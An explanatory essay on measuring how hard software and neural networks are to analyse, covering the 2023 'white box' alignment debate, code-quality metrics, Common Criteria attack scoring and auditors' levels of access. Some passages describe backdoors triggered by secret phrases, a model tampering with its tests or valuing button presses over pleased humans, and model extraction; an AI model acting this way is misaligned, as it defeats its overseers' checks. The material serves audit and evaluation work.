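# How the analysability of software is assessed, from compiled programs to neural networks

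## What "white box" and "black box" mean

The analysability of a system is the effort, in time, skill and money, that it takes to find out what the system does and why. The amount depends on the question. It usually takes less effort to learn whether a program connects to the internet than to learn why it preferred one chess move to another. Security analysts face this problem whenever they examine software that somebody else wrote. The problem is stranger with neural networks, because nobody wrote them line by line and even their makers have to study them after making them. People who discuss the problem often use the old metaphors of the white box and the black box, and they often mean different things by them.

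A programmer writes source code as text in a language such as C or Rust, with comments and with names for the quantities the program handles. A compiler is a program that translates this text into a binary, the file of machine instructions and data that a processor runs. The translation preserves the program's behaviour but removes most of what helps people read it. For example, a line of source code that refuses a sale if the balance is below the price becomes a comparison of two numbers and a jump to another address, with nothing in the instructions to show that one of the numbers is a balance.

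A neural network also runs on a processor, and the program that runs it can be quite short. Whether the network translates French or recognises dogs depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set by training. To process an input, the computer does multiplications and additions with the weights, layer by layer. The intermediate numbers it calculates for that input are called activations.

The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which an error or an output would change if that weight changed slightly. In a toy network with a single weight of 0.5, an input of 4 gives an output of 2. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 1, and its gradient with respect to the weight is 2 × (2 − 3) × 4 = −8, so raising the weight by 0.01 should lower the error by about 0.08. An algorithm called backpropagation computes this rate for billions of weights at once. Gradient descent, the standard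 way to train a network, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

### The words in four fields

In software testing, "black box" and "white box" describe the method of testing rather than the program, since both methods can be used on the same program. In black-box testing, the tester derives test cases from the specification. In white-box testing, the tester also reads the code and picks cases that exercise particular lines or branches. Suppose a shop's software should take 10% off orders above £100. The black-box tester tries £99, £100 and £101. The white-box tester reads the source, finds an unspecified branch for customers in one country, and writes a test for it.

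In research on attacks against machine-learning models, "white box" and "black box" describe the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Auditors of AI systems have adopted the terms, with several grades of access in between. White-box access does not imply that anyone understands the model. For example, a white-box attacker can make an image classifier mistake a bus for an ostrich by computing how the classifier's output changes with each pixel and adjusting the pixels accordingly, without knowing what the classifier computes internally.

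Explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions intelligible to people, has a nearly opposite concern. In this field, a black box is a model that people cannot follow even if they have all its weights. The computer scientist Jeff Clune told Scientific American that people understand the networks they build no better than they understand a human brain. By contrast, a credit score that adds up five weighted items is small enough to follow. One common remedy is to explain the large model after the fact. Jessica (2021), in *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, passes on a fellow blogger's warning that such explanations can miss key information and may amount to stories whose predictions happen to match the model's. A model that comes with an explanation can therefore still be a black box in this sense.

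Some writers think the label "black box" misdescribes the difficulty. According to *neural networks are rather transparent* (2017), a trained network is hard to understand mostly because the information it encodes is complex, and the label obscures this by suggesting that nobody could understand it even in principle. Robin K. Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, goes further in Communications of the ACM and calls deep learning a "number-crunching white box". Her example is a classifier that recognises dogs. People look inside it for a node that stands for a wet nose or fur, and call the classifier mysterious when they don't find one. Hill sees no reason to expect such a node. Past societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would expect a network to have nodes for those. People may not even know which features they use to recognise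 a dog; perhaps it is the gait or the tilt of the head.

Hill is right that a failure to find human categories proves little about whether any order exists. Her argument is less useful for practical questions. An engineer can accept all of it, and know that the answer lies somewhere in the arithmetic, without being any closer to finding out why the classifier mistook a particular wolf for a dog.

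Philosophers of science came to the subject through computer simulations, which have far more steps than anyone could check by hand. In a 2009 article on simulation methods, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge of it. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Epistemic opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A binary can be opaque to the customer who bought it but fairly plain to the programmer who has the source, and it may become less opaque to the customer after a month's work.

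Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three kinds of opacity by their cause. First, companies and governments deliberately keep some algorithms secret. Second, most people lack the training to read code, even when it is open to inspection. Third, the mathematics of machine learning works on a scale and in a number of dimensions that do not match the way people reason. The distinction is useful because each kind needs a different remedy. Publishing an algorithm removes the secrecy, and education helps people read the code, but the third kind remains even for a trained expert who has the published weights.

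Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what someone knows about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one actual run, with its particular hardware and data. The developer of a neural network can record every activation from a single run, which goes a long way towards run transparency, and can read all the code that trained the network. But the developer mostly lacks functional transparency, which would require a description of the procedure that the trained weights carry out.

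### The exchange of 2023

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether governments should pause AI development. Nora Belrose, head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). Her essay contains what she called the white box argument for optimism about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

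Belrose argued that artificial neural networks differ from brains because "we have full read-write access to their internals". They are a special type of computer program, and people can analyse and manipulate programs however they want "at essentially no cost". Her main example was gradient descent, which nobody can run on a brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and nobody can observe most of its activity. Non-invasive tools such as EEG and fMRI detect only coarse electrical activity and blood flow, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Parents and teachers therefore have to shape children from outside, with rewards and role models, and the results are uneven.

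Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected the same day in the comments on Belrose's essay. He gave the example of someone walking past a dumpster without knowing that it contains a suitcase with millions of dollars. In a sense the person can take the money at essentially no cost, but that is worth nothing to them unless they know it is there. He wrote that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and that people trying to work out what such models compute spend months on each project.

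Belrose answered that running a gradient-based optimiser costs almost nothing, and that she thought this was sufficient for good-enough alignment. She considered interpretability, her own field, a bonus, and was pessimistic about how useful research into circuits, the connected parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, would be.

Byrnes was willing to accept the description of a black box with a second output channel that delivers gradients, but he rejected the claim about analysis. He proposed giving a random software engineer a one-terabyte compiled binary, to do whatever they like with on a home computer, and asking whether it is closer to a white box or a black box. He predicted that most would say black, even though they could look at every bit, step through the execution and run decompilers, which reconstruct something like source code. Nobody seems to have polled engineers,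 but whatever they would answer, analysing the binary would plainly take a lot of work despite their complete access to it.

Belrose then said that differentiability, the property that makes gradients available, was "a pretty big part of the white box argument". She considered the terabyte binary a white box in a minimal sense, but said that moulding it into something useful would take a lot of work. Someone would have to decompile it and analyse it without running it. Rice's theorem limits what such analysis can prove, and the code might be obfuscated, although she noted that perfect black-box obfuscation is provably impossible. If she had a trillion weights instead, she could fine-tune the network, which means training it further to behave differently. If she worried that the old model was still there underneath, she could generate text from the fine-tuned one and train a fresh network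 on that, though this would take some computing.

Neural networks are easier to adjust than compiled programs, a difference that Byrnes's example partly obscures. Changing one byte of a binary may crash the program or have no effect, and there is no way to calculate how to alter a jump instruction to make the program slightly more polite. With a network, a developer who can score the behaviour can calculate which way to adjust every weight to improve it, without first finding the part responsible. This is an enormous practical advantage over working with a brain or a binary, even if the developer doesn't understand how the network works.

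Byrnes replied that being mouldable and being a white box have little to do with each other. A box with many knobs on the outside that change its behaviour can still be a black box. An old thermostat with a bimetallic strip and a broken dial only switches at one temperature, so nobody can mould it, yet anyone can understand it after thirty seconds of explanation. He also complained that Belrose kept defending weaker claims than the one she had made. He was right about the wording, since "analyze" was in the original sentence and neither the comparison with neurosurgery nor the ease of fine-tuning shows that analysis takes little effort. Another commenter, RobertM, added that researchers were taking weeks or months to work out what tiny slices of language models two generations old were doing.

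Rafael Harth offered a reading on which Belrose's sentence makes sense. Everything in a network is already visible without a five-million-dollar PET scanner, so the only difficulty left is understanding what it means. Harth called this a coherent conceptual difference, but conceded that it doesn't really help if understanding is hard enough. Neuroscientists would still benefit greatly from such access, since so much of the difficulty of studying brains is getting the measurements.

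The dispute resumed in December, after Belrose and Quintin Pope published a joint essay, *AI is easy to control*, that again called AIs white boxes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (So8res, 2023) that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". He thought that having the weights was a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. He also thought researchers would probably understand networks well enough to make them much more capable before they understood them well enough to align them.

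Soares admitted he had only skimmed the essay. Pope replied that he had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. It was "entirely about whitebox optimization being better at controlling stuff than blackbox optimization", and Pope said this held even if the person using the optimiser did not know how the system worked inside. Belrose also rested the case on white-box optimisation in a separate comment. By then, they were using "white box" roughly as an attacker with access to gradients would, with control as the aim, while Soares had read it as people in explainable AI would.

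Whether optimisation gives that much control is a separate dispute. Belrose had written that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick because its calculation includes everything in the network. On this view, gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because it favours simple solutions and the plan would do nothing to improve the model's ratings. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a post from the same month, denies that reading and writing weights and activations lets people control what an AI thinks about.

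Sam Marks raised a more specific worry in a comment on a post by Byrnes, though he counted white-box access as an advantage over the human case. Suppose a model learns that its trainers press a thumbs-up button when they are pleased, and that the button and the pleasure always go together during training. The model could come to value either pleased humans or pressed buttons, and both would earn the same score. Marks said the built-in leanings of networks might favour one over the other, but it was not obvious which. The example is a good test of Belrose's claim, because the gradient has full access to the network and the score still doesn't separate the two outcomes. Somebody would have to know that the difference exists to train against it.

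Marks was commenting on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, which proposes dropping both "white box" and "black box". Byrnes had come to accept that different fields use the terms differently, and he was sick of arguing about it. Belrose had earlier defended her usage by saying that calling networks black boxes was itself confusing and that she wanted to displace the habit. Byrnes replaced the terms with two facts that he hoped everyone could accept.

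The first fact is that a language model's behaviour is much harder to explain than that of ordinary software. If a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, finding a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it did not output "banana" might take decades of work. If the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, reliably does something odd, the people who work with its source code can usually explain it quickly, often in minutes. Some bugs take many person-years to understand, but they are rare. The second fact is that a language model's internals are much easier to access than a brain's. Anyone who trains a language model can view any of its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on the weights, whereas even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time. Byrnes thought that neither fact alone should make anyone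 optimistic or pessimistic about the risk from AI.

Kaj Sotala was not persuaded of the first point. Based on the interpretability results so far, he expected a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions in less than a decade, provided that architectures did not keep changing. He called this an intuition, and Byrnes's estimate of decades is no better supported by measurement.

### Access, understanding and change

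Much of this quarrel comes from treating three questions as one. The first is about access, meaning which parts of the system an analyst can read, run and alter. The second is about understanding, meaning whether people can correctly answer a question about why the system behaves as it does. The third is about change, meaning whether people can make the system behave differently in a way they chose. For the examples from the exchange, the answer differs from one question to the next.

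| System | Access | Understanding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a broken dial | Complete | Half a minute of explanation | None |
| Sealed box with knobs | Inputs, outputs and knobs | None needed to turn a knob | As far as the knobs go |
| Large binary on the analyst's disk | Every byte | Expensive | Possible, but usually after someone finds the right place |
| Network with its weights on disk | Every weight and activation | Expensive | Cheap for behaviour that someone can score |
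| Living human brain | A tiny fraction of the neurons | Partial | Indirect, by upbringing and reward |

The binary and the network have the same entries in every column except the last. Belrose's case is strongest in that column, and Byrnes's rests on the one before it. Access helps a developer understand and change a system but guarantees neither, and a developer can change a network without knowing how it worked before or after the change.

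Analysability belongs in the middle column, but assessing it requires first specifying what the analyst has to work with. Byrnes's two comparisons show why. In September he compared the network with a compiled binary, and the two looked alike. In December he compared it with the Linux kernel, and the network looked far worse. But the people who explain the kernel in minutes have its source code, including names and comments that a compiler discards, and many of them wrote parts of it. A network has no equivalent source text. The closer comparison is with an analyst who has only the kernel's binary and has never met its developers, and who would need much longer than a few minutes.

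## How analysability is measured

There is no agreed unit for the effort of finding out how a system works. Software engineers, security evaluators and machine-learning researchers have developed separate measures, most of them designed for a particular kind of analyst with a particular kind of access. A measure made for maintainers with the source code may be useless to someone who has only the binary.

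### Standards and code metrics

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 divides the quality of software and other computing products into nine characteristics. Its current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) places analysability under one of these, maintainability. According to the standard's definition, reproduced by the software architecture project arc42, a product is analysable to the extent that people can effectively and efficiently work out what an intended change would affect, diagnose faults, or find the parts they need to modify. Maintainers do this work, and they normally have the source code and often know the people who wrote it.

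ISO/IEC (2026) proposes three ratios for measuring analysability in a draft of the companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023. The first is the number of operations that the product logs divided by the number that need an audit trail. If a shop's software must record 40 kinds of operation and logs 36 of them, it scores 0.9. The second is the share of the product's diagnostic functions that help people find causes, and the third is the share of the required diagnostic functions that the developers have built.

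A note in the draft links these ratios to the effort maintainers spend on diagnosis, but calculating them doesn't require measuring that effort. Good logs help when something breaks. However, a company could log every request to a language model and every reply, score a perfect 1.0 on the first ratio, and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

Code-quality models work from the source text instead. A typical model measures the lines of code, the share of duplicated lines, and the complexity of each function, then grades each measurement against a threshold and combines the grades into a rating. This approach is plausible because larger programs take longer to read, and anyone who fixes a fault in duplicated code has to find the other copies too. The text matters because behaviour alone reveals little about maintainability. O'Reilly's *What is maintainability?* describes two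 hypothetical systems that always compute the same output, though one has source that is easy to modify and the other has source that is nearly impossible to understand.

The usual measure of complexity in such models is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It is the number of linearly independent paths through a piece of code, meaning the smallest set of routes from which one can build all the others. Here is a short function that works out what a shop charges for an order:

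```
charge(total, member, parcels):
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    if member:
        fee = 0
    else:
        fee = 4
    while parcels > 0:
        total = total + fee
        parcels = parcels - 1
    return total
```

The complexity is calculated from a graph of the function, with a node for each block of code and an arrow for each possible step from one block to the next. The function has eight blocks: the three tests, the discount, the two fees, the body of the loop and the return. Ten arrows connect them. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of nodes plus two, or 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. For simple code like this, counting the decisions (here two ifs and a while) and adding one gives the same result.

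The measure does not always reflect how hard a function is to understand. Renaming the variables to a, b and c makes the function harder to read but leaves the score at 4. A function that compares a number with eleven months in turn, and returns "December" if none of them match, scores 12, although it is easy to follow. The score is even less informative for neural networks, because it describes only the short program that runs the network. It stays the same whether the weights come from training or from a random number generator.

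The ISO/IEC draft lists cyclomatic complexity under modularity rather than analysability. The measure is the share of modules whose complexity is below a threshold that each organisation chooses.

### Testing the metrics on developers

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested whether 121 such metrics track understanding. Of these, 105 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, line counts and the length of names, described the code. Another 11 described the documentation, and 5 described the developer's experience and the popularity of the libraries in the code.

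The researchers chose 50 Java methods (Java's term for functions) from ten well-known systems, each with roughly 30 to 70 lines of actual code. Of the 63 participants, 13 were professional developers and most of the rest were undergraduates. Each was given up to eight methods, which produced 444 evaluations in all. Participants could look up the other code that a method used and search the web. After reading each method, they clicked a button to say whether they understood it.

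If they claimed to understand it, the website hid the code and asked three questions. One was about the meaning of a name in the code, one about the purpose of a call to another part of the same system, and one about the purpose of an outside component. The researchers recorded both the answers and the reading time, and combined them in a score:

timed understanding = share of correct answers × (1 − time taken ÷ longest time for that method)

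Someone who got two of the three questions right in half the longest time would score 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.33. Those who said they could not understand the method scored zero.

The metrics correlated only weakly with the outcomes, if at all. The researchers measured the relation between each metric and each outcome with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. After they removed metrics that largely duplicated each other, 73 were left. Of these, 51 had no correlation with any outcome, by the usual convention that anything below 0.1 in size counts as none. The largest correlations were about 0.16 in size, and one of those was in the opposite direction from what would be expected. Methods whose parts shared more vocabulary, which ought to be easier, tended to have slightly fewer correct answers. The correlation for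 years of Java experience was only 0.13.

Combining the metrics helped a little. A linear regression reached a correlation of 0.35 with the share of correct answers, but no model reached a correlation above 0.18 with reading time. The best classifier of whether someone had actually understood a method was wrong in a third of cases.

The methods were similar in length, but their average scores for timed understanding ranged from 0.06 for the hardest to 0.74 for the easiest, so there were large differences for a metric to detect. However, the study used single methods read mostly by students. It can't show that size and duplication are useless for comparing whole systems, where the differences are far greater.

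An example from Scalabrino and colleagues helps explain the failure. It is four short lines of code with clear names, and one line fetches a cookie for a web address. The code would score well on every readability metric, but a developer who has never used the library involved still doesn't know whether the call can return nothing or cause an error, and counting characters won't reveal this. The reader's prior knowledge matters a great deal. The share of correct answers varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person.

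The participants' own judgement was unreliable too. They claimed to understand the method in about 69% of evaluations, but in about 20% of all evaluations they made this claim and then got at least two of the three questions wrong. More than a quarter of their claims to understand were therefore mistaken, which is a good reason to distrust any study that only asks people whether they understood something.

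Later work is somewhat more favourable to Cognitive Complexity, a metric in the code-checking tool SonarQube that gives extra weight to nested conditions and counts a long list of simple cases only once. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) tested it against several kinds of evidence about understanding. According to *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), the validation found that the metric reliably predicted how long developers needed and how hard they rated the code. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) points out that the validation did not compare the strength of this correlation with that of other complexity metrics. Cognitive Complexity may therefore be useful for flagging source code that is hard to understand, but it has not been shown to work better than simpler counts, and its scores cannot be converted into hours of work.

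### Points for an attack

Security evaluators start from the effort an attack takes. The Common Criteria are an international framework for certifying the security of computing products. Their evaluation methodology, also published as ISO/IEC 18045, defines an attack's "attack potential" as roughly the effort of devising it and showing that it works on the product (Common Criteria, 2022). An evaluator scores five factors and adds the points.

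| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

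An attacker with "Basic" potential could succeed if the total is 9 or less. A total of 10 to 13 requires "Enhanced-Basic" potential, 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High", and 25 or more "Beyond High". If the window of opportunity is too short for the attack to work, the evaluator rules the attack out instead of giving it points.

An electronic door lock, invented for this example, has a maintenance code hidden in its software. An expert buys a few locks, reads out the software with specialised equipment, and needs only a few minutes at the real door. Finding the code takes four months without design documents, or two weeks with documents that the manufacturer shares with its partners under a confidentiality agreement.

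| Factor | Without the documents | With the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Four months: 13 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 24, High | 16, Moderate |

Having the documents lowers the time score by 11 points but adds 3 points for knowledge, because an attacker would first have to get hold of them. If the manufacturer published them on its website, the knowledge would add no points and the total would fall to 13. If only a few named employees had them, the knowledge would count as critical and add 11 points, for a total of 24. An attack without the documents also scores 24, but it takes four months with a disassembler, whereas this one takes two weeks once the attacker has corrupted or burgled someone.

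The table is the closest thing to a general scale of how difficult analysis is, and it includes factors that code metrics ignore, such as skill and equipment. But its numbers are conventions. Common Criteria says that they are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for particular technologies. Requiring an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, almost as many as increasing the time from a day to two months. Seven months and ten years both score 19. Evaluators also often estimate the figures for carrying out an attack without completing it.

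The score also combines the effort of finding something out with the effort of using it. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), evaluators score identifying an attack and exploiting it separately, then add the results. Only the identification score resembles a measure of analysability. Once someone has published a working script, thousands of people can repeat the attack without understanding it.

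The knowledge factor is hard to apply to neural networks because it assumes that somebody has the design knowledge and the attacker has to get it from them. The developer of a language model may not be able to explain it the way a lock's manufacturer can explain a lock. In addition, attack potential measures the least effort needed to achieve one particular result, and an attacker can find a way in without explaining the rest of the system.

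### Lipton's three notions

The best-known attempt to define transparency for learned models is *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton noticed that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished three meanings of transparency.

Simulatability applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A credit score with five weighted items is easily simulatable. A network that needs a million multiplications for each prediction is tiny by current standards, but someone doing one multiplication every ten seconds without stopping would take almost four months to work through one prediction.

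This is hard to measure by counting calculations. Lipton points out that a model can be large even when a single prediction takes little work. A decision tree, which sorts cases by asking one yes-or-no question after another, can have over a million different endings after twenty questions in a row. Any single prediction takes twenty steps, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. What counts as a "reasonable" time is also subjective, and someone who does all the arithmetic correctly may still not know why the answer came out as it did.

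Decomposability requires that each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation. For instance, one question in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure above 150. One could count the share of parts that have such an explanation, but the explanations may mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Each version looks readable, and a reader who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

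Algorithmic transparency applies to the training method. With a linear model, mathematicians can describe the shape of the error surface and prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton wrote that deep learning had no comparable guarantee. A proof of this kind helps someone who has to retrain a model on new data, but it doesn't show what any particular weight is for.

These three notions don't form a single scale, because they can rank the same two models in opposite ways. A linear model with 100,000 inputs has a transparent training method, but nobody could simulate it by hand. A neural network with six weights can be simulated in a minute, but its training method isn't transparent in the same sense. Lipton concluded that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact network can be more transparent than a very large tree.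 This is a good reason not to judge a model by its family, but it doesn't give regulators a way to estimate how long an audit will take.

### What a cost figure needs

A more modest approach is to report the time or money that a particular analysis took, rather than a universal score. To compare two systems this way, readers need to know the question asked, the access given, the analyst and their tools, the time or money spent, and how somebody checked the answer. A complete statement might read: "Two analysts with five years' experience and a commercial decompiler received the binary without its source code. They took 30 hours to list every server the program contacts, and a colleague who had the source code confirmed the list."

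Each part can change the result a great deal. If the colleague had found two more servers, the analysts would have spent the 30 hours reaching a wrong answer. If the analysts had written a similar program the year before, the figure would be a poor guide to how long a newcomer would need. Without knowing the measurement conditions, it is also hard to interpret specialised scores, such as the understanding rate in reverse-engineering studies, readability scores for decompiled code and faithfulness scores for circuits.

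People most often leave out the question the analyst is trying to answer, and a different question can reverse which of two systems is easier to analyse. In a hypothetical example, one lender decides on loans with a large program of handwritten rules that can fetch anything from a customer database. Another uses a neural network that receives twelve numbers, such as income and existing debts, and returns a score. The same analyst gets the first lender's binary, and the second lender's weights along with the short program that runs them. She can run both systems as often as she likes. The times below are invented, but the reasons they differ are realistic.

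| Question | Binary | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system read the applicant's postcode? | Three days | One hour |
| Which condition caused this refusal? | Four hours | Three weeks, for a partial answer |

To answer the first question for the binary, the analyst has to find every place where the program fetches data and follow what happens to it. For the network, she only has to read the list of twelve inputs and confirm that the surrounding program passes nothing else, since the network can compute only with the numbers it receives.

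To answer the second question, she can run the binary in a debugger, which pauses a program between instructions, and work backwards from the refusal to the comparison that triggered it. The program might have refused the applicant because their debts exceeded 40% of income. She can check this by lowering the debts slightly and running the program again. The network has no such comparison, because all twelve numbers pass through the same layers of arithmetic and contribute to the score together.

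Most of the gap would disappear if the regulator's question were worded slightly differently, to ask whether applicants from some postcodes are refused more often than others. The analyst could run both systems on the same past applications and count the refusals, which would take about the same effort for each. The network's refusal rates might well differ between postcodes even though postcode is not one of its inputs, because incomes and debts vary from one district to the next.

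## What different levels of access allow

An auditor can count refusals by postcode using only a system's inputs and outputs, but must look inside the system to find the cause of one refusal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access to AI systems into four kinds, and most later schemes build on this classification.

Black-box and white-box access have the same meanings as in research on attacks. White-box access includes the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies between the two and gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system's development, such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor can have this material without having the weights.

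Casper and colleagues also classify access to source code as "outside-the-box" access. A language model's source code only describes how to train and run the model, whereas an accounting program's source code is the fullest description of what the program does.

### Inputs and outputs

With black-box access, an analyst can measure how often a program or network behaves in a given way on the inputs they think to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. They are such evidence only if the company gives the auditor the same system it gives everyone else.

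Rare behaviour is much harder to find. Suppose a program has a secret login that opens with one particular password of 12 lower-case letters and digits. There are about 4.7 quintillion such passwords, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take 150 million years. An analyst with the binary can look for the instructions that check the password. A network can have a similar backdoor if somebody trained it to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding these backdoors. An analyst with the weights may not find the phrase either, since no single instruction checks for it.

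Outputs also don't show which part of a service produced them. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and the model may not know the answer anyway. Asking the model why it refused is not a reliable way to find out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers let evaluators switch off the filters or test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. OpenAI has given some outside testers models both with and without safety mitigations. Testers with this access still see only inputs and outputs, but they can tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

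### Recovering internals from outside

An analyst can sometimes work out how a system is built without examining its internals. To decode a drawing program's file format, she could save a picture of a circle 100 pixels wide, change the circle's width to 101, and save the picture again as a new file. If the only difference between the two files is one byte that changed from 100 to 101, that byte very probably stores the width.

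The same method works on messages between computers. The developers of Samba, free software for sharing files between Unix and Windows machines, worked out much of Microsoft's file-sharing protocol by watching the traffic. If the messages are encrypted, an eavesdropper learns little beyond their size and timing, but an analyst who controls one of the two computers may be able to read them there.

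In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) similarly recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage language models through the public interface, for under $20. This layer turns the model's activations into a score for each possible next word. The copy matched the original except for a change of coordinates, which cannot be determined from the outputs. The researchers also confirmed the models' widths, the number of activations that pass from one layer to the next, as 1,024 and 2,048. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the width for under $200 and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

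The researchers tested the attack on six open models whose widths they already knew. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For the smallest version of GPT-2, it was 757 instead of 768. The researchers found that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions, which its published specification doesn't mention.

But one layer is a small part of a large model. Earlier researchers had reconstructed nearly exact copies of some small networks from queries, but Carlini and colleagues report that none of those methods scales to commercial language models. After the 2024 work, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Charnock and colleagues still count this kind of leak among the risks of showing probabilities to outside evaluators.

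Extraction can also mean copying a model's behaviour, for instance by training a new model on a commercial model's answers. The copy may give similar answers, but it has its own weights, so studying them is a poor way to learn how the original works.

### Probabilities and other partial internals

Suppose a model gives a one-word forbidden answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the interface reports the probability of that word, one query is enough to learn it. For ordinary programs, partial access to internals usually means logs, error messages and crash reports. A crash report that names the function that failed can save days of searching, but it gives no information about the functions that worked.

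"Grey-box" has become almost as ambiguous as the older terms. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or its close equivalents, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a scheme for investigating incidents, uses the term for an investigator who has the logs, the prompts in force and the records of an agent's actions, but no access to the model's internals. Such an investigator can establish which command deleted a customer's files, whereas an evaluator whose "grey-box access" covers some activations but no logs can't.

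### Full access to the internals

Black-box tests can show that a behaviour exists, but a finite number of them cannot show that it never occurs. An analyst with the binary can, for example, get good evidence that a program doesn't leak a customer's password by finding every instruction that can send data over the network and checking that none of them can access the password.

Casper and colleagues hope for similar evidence about networks. Their example is an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to self-described liberals and conservatives. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is weaker than the evidence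 from the binary, because a better classifier might succeed where earlier ones failed.

Gradients make it easier to search for inputs that cause a model to fail. Attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models by using an open model's gradients to find such inputs, then trying them on the closed model. Fine-tuning can show whether a model still has a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove, since a small number of examples may bring it back.

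An auditor can do most of this analysis without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot take the weights away. Such an arrangement is difficult to build because the results of some analyses would let people reconstruct the weights.

### Documents, data and developers

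An analyst may learn from the instructions in the first lender's binary that it refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, but not whether 40% was a legal requirement, a business decision or a typing error. To find that out, the analyst needs the documentation or the person who wrote the rule. With a neural network, the training data can help trace a behaviour to its origin, and it can show whether the model was trained on the questions in a test.

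Source code shows what goes into a neural network, which filters surround it and what training rewarded, but not what the network learned. If the code rewards a coding model whenever a set of tests passes, an auditor knows to check whether the model has learned to tamper with the tests. The auditor can't find this out from the code, which would be the same either way.

According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed while lobbying the EU in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always verify an AI system's performance better than reading its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is fairly plausible for a neural network, but it is not a reason to deny auditors the weights, which are neither source code nor outputs.

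Access to staff is harder to arrange. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a long list of what assessors may get, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), but each gets only what its evaluation needs.

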